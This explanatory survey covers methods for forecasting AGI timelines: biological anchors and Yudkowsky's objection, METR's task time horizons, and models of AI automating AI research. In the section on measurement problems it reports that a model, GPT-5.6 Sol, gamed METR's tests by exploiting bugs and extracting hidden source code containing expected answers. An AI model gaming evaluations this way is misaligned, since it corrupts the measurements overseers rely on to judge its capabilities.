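### Yudkowsky's objection

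Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021). His essay opens with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who projected in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Yudkowsky argues that the amount of computation in a brain, or in all of evolution, is almost no guide to how much an AI needs, because engineers will not build AI the way evolution built brains. He thinks the timing will depend mainly on when somebody finds the right method. Similarly, the price of engine power would have been a poor guide to when people would learn to build aeroplanes, which nobody could do at any price in 1900 but many could do by 1920.

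His view gets some support from the size of the gap between the anchors. Estimates based on a human lifetime and on evolution differ by a factor of ten trillion, which would not happen if biology put tight limits on the answer.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but argued in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method is still useful for setting limits. He reasoned that training one enormous model is a crude way to build AI, so the year in which it becomes affordable is a rough latest date, and a cleverer method would only bring AI sooner. Yudkowsky had already argued that 2050 is too late to be a median if researchers will predictably find methods that need less computation, and that it isn't a latest date if they will need more computation than biology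 suggests because they don't know what they are doing.

Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did but offered few numbers. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a review of the dispute, mentions a not entirely serious even-odds bet on 2030 that he made with the economist Bryan Caplan.

Another reply is that Cotra stated her assumptions, so other people could find and replace the wrong ones, which they can't do with Yudkowsky's intuition. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, partly supports this reply. It argues that most of Cotra's picture has held up, including the steady gains from larger training runs, and that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not appeared. But Yudkowsky was right that her forecast was too late. The retrospective considers a date in the 2050s implausible now and traces most of the error to one input, the speed of algorithmic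 progress.

This defends the half of the model that Yudkowsky attacked least. People have since measured how fast computing power and algorithms improve, but nobody can measure how much computation transformative AI needs until it exists. Astral Codex Ten notes that the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the result. The post leaves open whether that reflects good design or luck.

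### The direct approach

In 2023 the research group Epoch AI tried to estimate the requirement without using biology. Its "direct approach" relies on scaling laws, which describe how much better a language model predicts human text with more computing power for training. The gap between the model's predictions and perfect ones determines how quickly an ideal judge could tell the model's writing from a person's.

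If each word multiplies the judge's odds by 1.01 on average, she needs about 230 words to make them ten times what they were at the start, because 1.01 to the power of 230 is about 10. If more training shrinks the gap to a hundredth of that size, she needs about 23,000 words, the length of a long scientific paper. If she cannot tell a model's papers from a good researcher's over that length, the model can presumably do the thinking that goes into one. The analyst chooses a length, works out how small the gap must be, uses the scaling law to find the computation needed, and then projects when developers can afford it, much as Cotra did. The result is the date at which models reach what Epoch AI, quoted by Hadshar, calls "human level performance on a transformative task".

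This method has the advantage of starting from measurements of real AI systems, but it depends on the scaling law holding far beyond the largest model anyone has trained. The analyst also has to choose how long the texts must be. If cutting the gap to a tenth takes a million times as much computation, then requiring texts ten times as long adds six orders of magnitude to the estimate, almost half the distance between Cotra's lowest and highest anchors. The test is also stricter than necessary, because an AI could do excellent research in a style that any judge would immediately recognise as an AI's. The method is therefore better for estimating the latest date than the most likely one.

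### Models compared with judgement

Also in 2023, Epoch AI compared ten published forecasts, five from explicit models and five from the judgement of a person or group. The comparison did not include the direct approach. Staff members rated how much they trusted each forecast, and Epoch AI used the ratings as weights.

| Forecast | Chance by 2050 | Median | Weight in its group |
|---|---|---|---|
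| **Models** | | | |
| Cotra's biological anchors | 47% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 11% | After 2100 | 0.28 |
| Past jumps in economic growth | 8% | After 2100 | 0.16 |
| Rate of important AI discoveries | 8% | After 3000 | 0.03 |
| Copying a human brain into software | 25% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| *Weighted average of models* | 27% | 2089 | |
| **Judgement** | | | |
| Samotsvety forecasting team | 60% | 2043 | 0.40 |
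| Metaculus, October 2022 | 63% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Cotra's own view, 2022 | 60% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky | 44% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 40% | 2059 | 0.08 |
| *Weighted average of judgement* | 57% | 2045 | |

The 44-year gap between the averages comes largely from the three models that use only historical rates, rather than from a general disagreement between models and people. These three carry 47% of the weight, and their probability lies mostly after 2100, which pulls the models' average from the 2050s to 2089. The two models that look at the technology itself, Cotra's and the one about copying brains, have medians in the 2050s or 2060s. The people in the second group had seen recent AI systems and evidently thought those systems were relevant evidence.

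Epoch AI warns that the models' average depends heavily on the weights. One staff member gave Cotra's model a weight of 0.42, while another gave it 0.83. The ten forecasts also define AGI or transformative AI differently, and they are not independent, since Cotra appears in both groups and Karnofsky drew on several of the models when he formed his own view.

### Growth since 2020

The inputs for growth in computing have proved the least accurate. In 2025 John Crox, a critic of Davidson's later work, compared the earlier assumptions with Epoch AI's data, and Astral Codex Ten reports his figures. Cotra's assumption about computing prices was close. So was her assumption about spending, which suggests that the superforecasters' much lower spending figures were the wrong ones to use. She had not allowed for longer training runs, and her largest error by far was in her assumption about algorithms.

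| Growth per year | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power in the largest training runs | About 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

(The 2.8 comes from dividing the assumed total by the assumed gain from algorithms. The assumed total is higher than the growth on the worked path, about 2.5 times a year, because that path starts after the rapid increase in spending that Cotra expected before 2025.)

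Cotra's figure for algorithms came mainly from one paper, "Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks". It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months. Cotra thought that progress on a narrow test would be faster than progress towards transformative AI, so she lengthened the halving time to about 30 months. Later measurements imply a halving time of less than eight months. Matching AlexNet had become an easy problem, and research has since found that algorithms improve much faster on hard ones. If she had used 16 months, the worked path would have ended around 2039 instead of 2044.

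Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this part of the model. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* had already noted that most of her effort went into the anchors and relatively little into prices, algorithms and spending. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster. He criticised her for using single values for such inputs instead of ranges, which made the model overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

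A simple way to see how much the growth rate matters is to start from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020 and assume that effective compute grows at a constant rate until it reaches each of Cotra's medians.

| Anchor | Reached at 3.6 times a year | Reached at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2028 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 2035 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2037 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 2040 | 2031 |
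| Long horizon | 2044 | 2033 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

The choice of anchor matters much less at the measured rate than at the assumed rate. A tenfold error in the computing requirement moves the date by about one year instead of nearly two, and the gap between the lifetime and evolution anchors shrinks from 24 years to 13. Developers have apparently already used more computing power than the lifetime anchor requires without producing transformative AI. This is evidence against that anchor, though Cotra gave it a weight of only 5%.

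Crox got a similar date from a more elaborate model. In 2023, Davidson added AI's own contribution to research to Cotra's framework, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's growth figures, it gave 2030. That agrees with many current forecasts, but the agreement does not confirm the model, because Crox corrected the inputs after seeing five years of data and the estimate of how much computing power AGI requires remains untested.

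The later dates in the table also depend on growth continuing at the same pace, which is disputed. The threefold gain from algorithms is the least certain input, because measured rates differ by a factor of ten between tasks and nobody can measure the rate for a task that no AI can yet do.

Even with perfect data on computing, the model would be little help in predicting what AI will be able to do next year. Cotra admitted in 2022 that she had not been able to tell how well a network would write software by comparing its size with an animal's brain. She illustrated the difficulty by asking how good a mouse would be at coding if people had bred mice for it over millennia. Forecasters could check the model against newly released systems only by noting that none was yet transformative. By 2025 AI systems could do programming tasks that take people an hour or more, so forecasters could measure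 progress on such tasks directly and extrapolate from it.

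## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

Most extrapolations of task length use METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The AI Futures Project considers METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Nathan Witkin quotes this assessment in *Against the METR graph* and argues that the test shows almost nothing about whether such AIs are coming. Forecasters using the same measurements can arrive at a date in 2027 or in the 2030s, depending on the growth rate and success rate they choose and the time horizon they take to mean AGI.

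### From timed tasks to a number

METR's task suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that a computer can mark. A person needs about a second for the easiest tasks, about 45 minutes to train a simple classifier, and about four hours to train a robust image model.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its results, explains how METR measures a task's length. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

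METR then runs the AI six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to its successes and failures against the logarithm of human time. The curve has the form

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*L*/*h*)^*b*),

where *p* is the chance of success, *L* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *L* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

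The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The curve through those two points has a *b* of about 0.58 and gives the model a 96% chance of completing a one-minute task, 71% for a one-hour task and 33% for a 16-hour task.

A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about five hours, which AI agents usually finish several times faster. An AI's chance of success varies between tasks of that length rather than being 50% on each. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

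### How fast the horizon has grown

The table combines figures from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger task suite in January, with one figure from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) and the last reading on METR's results page.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | METR |
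| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | Lee |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | METR |

These numbers depend on the task suite. On the original tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes, so the new suite and testing software raised the unchanged model's measured horizon by more than half. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent values by up to 20%.

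Forecasters quote three doubling times. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster in 2024. Later estimates of the recent trend are often about four months. Using the January suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, 131 days for those released since 2023, and 196 days for the whole series.

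These rates cover different periods in the same data. A trend line that starts in 2024 leaves out earlier years of slower progress, but it relies on fewer models, and the newest of those are the hardest to measure. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts recent growth at about ten times a year, or a doubling every 110 days. It predicts that the pace will fall in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with a checkable result) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Companies can increase a small part of their budget much faster than the whole budget, so rapid growth from that source would not last.

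METR published a further update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The models did worse on tasks where success required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

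### From a trend to a date

If the horizon is *H*₀ today and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ · 2^(*t*/*d*).

Solving for time gives *t* = *d* · log₂(*H*/*H*₀), or the number of doublings multiplied by the length of each.

If the 50% horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, when METR evaluated Mythos Preview, a working month of 167 hours is 10.4 times as long, or 3.4 doublings away. A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long, or seven doublings away. The same model's 80% horizon was only about four hours, so reaching either length at 80% reliability would take two more doublings.

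| Doubling time | Working month at 50% | Working year at 50% | Working year at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months (January 2027) | 20 months (November 2027) | 26 months (May 2028) |
| 4 months | 14 months (May 2027) | 28 months (July 2028) | 36 months (March 2029) |
| 7 months | 24 months (March 2028) | 49 months (April 2030) | 63 months (June 2031) |

An error in the starting point has a fairly small effect on the forecasts. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 32 hours, twice the estimate, every date moves earlier by one doubling time, which is between three and seven months. An error in the doubling time matters more because it applies to every doubling, so its effect grows with the distance to the target. Using a doubling time of seven months instead of 89 days delays the forecast date for tasks that take a working month by 14 months, and for tasks that take a working year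 by more than two years.

A similar calculation in early 2025 started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the leading model, which had a horizon of 50 minutes. In an online discussion of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, one of METR's researchers said that, by extrapolation, AI would reach a one-month horizon in 2027 on the faster trend and in 2029 or 2030 on the slower one. The horizon has since grown faster than the seven-month trend, so even that trend, extrapolated from Mythos Preview, now reaches one month in early 2028.

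### If the doublings get faster

The formula assumes that every doubling takes equally long. If each takes only a fraction *r* of the time of the one before, and the first takes *d* months, then *n* doublings take

*d* · (1 − *r*^*n*) / (1 − *r*).

This total approaches *d* / (1 − *r*) as *n* grows, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time and the horizon becomes unlimited on a definite date. Here are the waits from March 2026 if the first doubling takes four months.

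| Each doubling is shorter than the last by | Working month | Working year | Unlimited horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14 months | 28 months | Never |
| 10% | 12 months | 21 months | 40 months (July 2029) |
| 20% | 11 months | 16 months | 20 months (November 2027) |

The assumption hardly affects the forecast for a horizon of one working month, but it almost entirely determines the forecast for an unlimited horizon, and the data can't yet show whether 0%, 10% or 20% is right. The METR researcher in the online discussion said the paper had not published a forecast for an unlimited horizon because choosing between 10% and 20% would have meant relying heavily on prior beliefs.

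METR compared how well several curves fit the trend across AI models released between 2019 and March 2025. An exponential fit much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing and the ceiling of such a curve is very hard to estimate from its early part.

The strongest evidence for faster doublings since then is METR's November report on Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It draws partly on Anthropic's internal test scores, which began to rise about twice as fast around October 2025, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. But METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think faster growth in spending and other inputs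 may explain much of the acceleration. Also, if the growth rate increased only once, growth would still be exponential at the new rate. For the horizon to become unlimited by 2029, the acceleration has to continue.

### What can go wrong with the measurement

Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's January suite are longer than 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR had human timings for just 5 of its 31 long tasks, so its lengths for the others were partly guesses. Locating the midpoint of a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes, and a model that passes most of the hard tasks has few failures. As a result, METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. At four months per doubling, that interval spans 15 months of progress. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration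 in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

Cheating can change the result even more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had run with its standard setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated these attempts. That range spans at least 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. METR (2026) said the figure depended heavily on how it detected and scored cheating, and it considered none of the values reliable. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

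METR has responded partly by using other tests. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) used five tasks related to AI research. The group has also proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget below which an AI improves a piece of work more cheaply than people do. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial, which used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. People in the contest spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. Unlike a pass-or-fail task, the measure can register partial progress, but it has no long history to extrapolate from.

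In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praises the care that went into the tasks but argues that the time they take people is a flawed measure of their difficulty. A task can take a long time because it is hard, or only because there is a lot of it. METR partly avoids this problem by excluding work that divides easily. For example, it counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, not as a thousand-hour task. Witkin objects that METR's human sample is very small and biased towards its own researchers' peers.

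METR's timings also come from people who are new to the code. Someone who already knows a project might finish up to ten times faster, so Mythos Preview's 16 hours could correspond to less than two hours of that person's work. Reaching a month of that person's work would take 3.3 more doublings than the table assumes, which would roughly double the wait.

### Reliability and untidy work

Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* calls 50% success a low bar and points out that nobody has time horizons for 95% or 99% success. METR replies that measuring these accurately would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which are very similar to each other.

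If METR is right about the trend, requiring greater reliability delays the date by a fixed but possibly large amount. Extending Claude Opus 4.5's curve to a 99% success rate gives a horizon of about seven seconds, which is more than 11 doublings below its 50% horizon. At four months per doubling, that is a delay of nearly four years. The extension goes well beyond what the data can support, so the four years only indicate how much the required success rate may matter. People also fail some tasks, and METR's averages leave out those who failed.

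METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin lists differences that METR described in 2025: a computer can score every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, and few involve a scarce resource or a penalty for mistakes. METR found that AI did worse on the messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that AI's time horizon is much shorter on real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used figures published by OpenAI and Google on the tasks their own staff give to AI. He calculated 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. Projections from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. If the gap stayed at 33 times, every forecast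 date would move back by about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. Naam's more damaging finding is that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly than projected between June and October. If he is right, the benchmark's doubling time doesn't apply to real work.

Four months at one company is a short record, though. Staff may also give AI harder work as they come to trust it, which would hold down the measured success rate while the models improved. The dispute about messy work goes beyond METR's chart, but anyone who uses the chart to predict when AI will automate research has to make some allowance for messy work.

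### Which horizon would count as AGI

Forecasters still have to decide how long a task an AI must be able to complete to count as AGI. A month may be too short. People can break most longer projects into month-long pieces, but somebody has to choose the pieces, notice when the plan is failing and judge the results, and models were weakest at judgement in the November tests. Marcus objects that a software engineer's real job may include overseeing projects that last months or years.

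METR's founding paper suggested that AGI would have an infinite horizon. The horizon compares AI with people, so a system that could do all human work would not fall behind at any task length. Exponential growth with a constant doubling time never reaches an infinite horizon. Forecasters who accept this definition can therefore get a date only by assuming that doublings keep getting faster, and the date will depend mostly on the assumed acceleration.

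In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* used the trend to derive a median forecast of three years to AGI. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* had argued in 2025 that the original study said little about AGI beyond providing evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. That evidence is weaker now that the horizon has grown faster than the original trend of doubling every seven months, but the objection to inferring an AGI date directly from the trend still holds.

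METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs, partly because the tasks cover so few kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. AGI would therefore require progress in some of the slower areas too. If the horizon in one of them were 1,000 times shorter than in software and grew at the same rate, it would be ten doublings behind. With a doubling time of four months, AI would reach a one-year horizon in software in July 2028 and in the slower area in November 2031.

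## Models in which AI speeds up AI research

Extending the trend in time horizons gives a very early date for AGI only if the doublings keep getting faster. Models of automated research give a reason to expect this, which the trend alone does not. If AI does part of the work of developing AI, each improvement brings the next one sooner. How far this feedback loop goes depends mainly on how quickly the remaining research gets harder.

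### When the loop speeds up and when it slows down

A company that has handed all its AI research to AI and can't get any more chips can progress only through better software, which lets the same chips do more. Suppose that each doubling of the company's total research effort to date yields *r* doublings of software quality, and that AI researchers work twice as fast each time software quality doubles.

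Each new doubling of software then needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the last one, but the researchers supply that effort twice as fast. It therefore takes

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the doubling before it. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long. If *r* is above 1, the doublings get faster, which people in the field call a software intelligence explosion. If *r* is below 1, they get slower, even though AI does all the work. The table shows both cases for a first doubling of six months.

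| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for software to become 32 times better | Time to become about 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 20 months | 26 months |
| 1 | The same | 30 months | 5 years |
| 0.75 | 26% longer | 50 months | 17½ years |

The first doubling takes the same amount of time at all three companies, and the second takes between five and eight months. An outside observer could easily fail to tell the companies apart for a year, although one is 26 months from a thousandfold improvement and another is more than 17 years away.

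Limited computing power can slow this loop, because AI researchers need chips to run experiments. If a thousand of them share one small cluster, they will spend much of their time waiting for results. Suppose that doubling the labour without adding computing power multiplies research output by 2^*a*, where *a* is below 1. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/*r* − *a*) times as long as the last, and the loop speeds up only if *r* × *a* is greater than 1. If *a* is 0.5, doubling the labour raises research output by only 41%. A company with an *r* of 1.5 is then below the threshold, and each of its software doublings takes 12% longer than the one before.

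Real companies also buy more chips every year, and better algorithms reduce the compute that some experiments need, so progress could be faster than in this example. But the example shows why two people who agree that AI will soon do all the research can disagree by decades about when later advances will come.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson's 2023 model was the first detailed attempt to include this loop in a forecast of AGI. It takes its computing requirement from Cotra's biological anchors and, as AI Futures Project describes it, splits the research behind AI software and chips into many tasks. As effective compute grows, AI automates more of these tasks. The amount of research done depends on the share automated and on the chips available for running AI and for experiments. That research improves the software, with diminishing returns, and better software raises effective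 compute again.

Most of the acceleration comes late in the automation of research tasks. In the simplest case, where all tasks take equally long and people have to do whatever AI can't, automating 20% of tasks leaves people with 80% of the work, so research goes at most 1.25 times as fast. Automating half makes it up to twice as fast, and automating 90% up to ten times as fast.

Davidson's central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. The estimate depends heavily on how much more effective compute AI needs for the last task than for the first 20%. If it needs 10,000 times as much, getting there would take seven years with effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, the rate that Cotra's inputs implied. Automation would raise the growth rate along the way, which makes three years plausible. If it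 needs 100 times as much, getting there would take less than four years even without any help from AI.

Epoch AI's GATE, a later model of the same kind, predicts AGI in 2034 at its median settings, compared with about 2030 for Davidson's model with updated inputs. Both use Cotra's untested estimate of how much computing AGI requires.

### Three ways to locate the automated coder

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, avoids comparisons with the brain. In its first stage, AI automates coding. In the second, it automates research judgement, and in the third, it improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. Each author supplies a range for every uncertain input, and the model runs many simulations with values drawn from those ranges. The group says it has data for only some of the inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

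The first stage ends with the automated coder. The model projects how effective compute will grow, but it also requires an estimate of how much effective compute an automated coder takes. Three methods have been used to make that estimate.

The forecaster picks the METR time horizon that an automated coder would have, and the model calculates when AI will reach it. Picking the horizon is difficult, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an automated coder. In April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he required at 80% reliability from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone moves the date about six months earlier.

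The authors now prefer to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI is no help at all, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. In August 2026 Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time of the excess at five months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in about May 2028. (The full model adds the effects of automation, hiring and chip supply.)

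The advantage of this is that people can say roughly how much uplift an automated coder would give, but nobody knows how much AI gives today. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study whose estimate METR itself thought was too low, would put the automated coder in the spring of 2030. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April 2026 survey, which would bring it forward to the autumn of 2027. The doubling time also relies heavily on such surveys. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report and found that the survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating their own speed-up.

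The third method uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The forecaster guesses what a company's revenue would be when it first has an automated coder. Revenue is much harder to exaggerate than answers to staff surveys, but it depends on prices and on how many chips a company sets aside for customers, as well as on how good the AI is. The trend is also unsteady. According to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026), the combined revenue of the frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026, as fast-growing Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

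Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave him almost the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is some evidence for the date, because he chose the inputs without calculating the results. But he already had a view about when the automated coder would arrive when he chose them, and the authors acknowledge that this could have biased his choices.

### From coding to research judgement

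An automated coder makes experiments quicker to set up, but someone still has to decide which ones are worth running and interpret the results. The AI Futures Project calls this skill research taste. The second stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher, an AI whose research taste matches that of the best human researcher.

Faster coding helps researchers more when coding is a larger part of their job. Thomas Kwa of METR has modelled what the rise in Anthropic's code output implies for its researchers. A reader commented on his post that if half of a researcher's time goes on other things and each idea needs a fixed amount of code, even instant coding can at most double her output. In practice, she would probably switch to projects that need more code, which would raise the limit but make the extra code less valuable.

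The model's second stage therefore goes quickly if AI already has good research taste when it masters coding, or if its taste improves fast as effective compute grows. The estimate of how fast taste improves is indirect, based on how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other skills. In August 2026 Halstead cited more direct evidence from P-Zero Research, whose preliminary results showed that Claude Opus 5 was about as good as human experts at judging research on tasks with checkable answers. He took this as a sign that human-level coding was closer too. It is uncertain whether the result carries over to research without checkable answers, and METR's tests in November found that models were weakest at that kind of judgement.

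### From AGI to superintelligence

In the third stage, AI does all the research. This stage lasts until AI approaches the limits of intelligence, and AI becomes superintelligent before then. In the model, an AI is superintelligent if, across virtually all cognitive tasks, its lead over the best humans is twice as large as their lead over the median professional.

The threshold from the simple equation also applies here, as the point at which successive doublings of research speed get faster when only taste improves, with no extra chips and no better coding. In Lifland's median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last. But the doublings get faster in 38% of his simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in the model behind *AI 2027*, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

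A simulation below the threshold can still reach superintelligence, but more slowly, because companies keep adding chips. Lifland's model gives a 26% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three years. He raises these by hand to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out automated chip production and the rest of the economy.

The simulations range from ones in which superintelligence arrives months after a superhuman AI researcher to ones in which progress from the loop slows and superintelligence doesn't arrive until there is more computing power. The delay could be long under the simple equation, in which twelve doublings take 29 years if *r* is 0.75, the first doubling takes six months and there are no new chips.

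The same inputs tend to make both stages fast. Of the simulations that produce a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a stronger acceleration than the *AI 2027* model, about twice the share among all simulations. On this model, anyone who becomes convinced that AGI is coming very soon should therefore also expect the second stage to be shorter. Kokotajlo doubts this because he thinks that if AGI comes late, the world will have so many more chips by then that the second stage could go extremely fast.

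Practical delays also matter more when the whole process takes only months. Until August 2026 the model assumed that a company could use a better algorithm immediately, although it has to train a new AI first. Including the training time made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead suspects that the model still omits other such delays, so in a quarter of his simulations he requires at least six months between the automated coder and AI that matches top experts at everything.

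### titotal's critique

In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of the model behind *AI 2027*. It focused on the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes about 10% less time than the one before. Under this assumption, titotal objected, the starting point hardly affects the forecast date. If the first doubling takes four months, an AI with a one-hour horizon will reach a horizon of one working year in 27 months, while an AI with a one-second horizon will take 36. The date therefore depends mainly on the 10% figure and very little on how good today's AI is. titotal found little empirical support for that figure and also argued that the curve fitted past horizons badly when extended backwards.

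The authors defend the curve's shape with the theoretical argument that AI's horizon must eventually become unlimited. This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards at some point, but it doesn't show that the bend will come in the next few years or how sharp it will be. Kokotajlo still prefers the accelerating curve. In December 2025 he calculated that replacing it with a steady exponential would move his date for the automated coder from 2029 to 2034, or only to 2030 if the horizon kept doubling every four months.

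AI Futures Project also changed its mind about the model's estimate of the speed-up from AI weaker than a superhuman coder, which titotal had criticized. Its December post acknowledges that the old model ignored diminishing returns. In that model, if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast for ever, with no allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. A bug had also made the speed-up from intermediate systems too large.

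With Lifland's median settings and an accelerating curve in both models, a superhuman coder arrives in January 2027 in the old model and December 2031 in the new one. About two years of this five-year difference come from the new model's smaller speed-up before full automation. Counting experiments as a separate input adds about a year, slower growth in chips and staff adds another, and new estimates of other inputs account for the remaining year. The forecasters say these corrections changed their views more than any new evidence about AI did.

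### The medians since April 2025

The group's forecasts have moved later once and earlier three times. Most of the dates below come from its own posts, but Lifland's April 2026 forecast comes from AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). All the dates are the forecasters' overall judgements, not the model's raw output.

| Published | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
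|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated coder | Before 2030 (60% by January 2030) |
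| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | All authors | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 |

The rows don't all concern the same milestone. A superhuman AI researcher is harder to build than an automated coder, so the forecast changed more between April and November 2026 than the difference in years shows. The last two updates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

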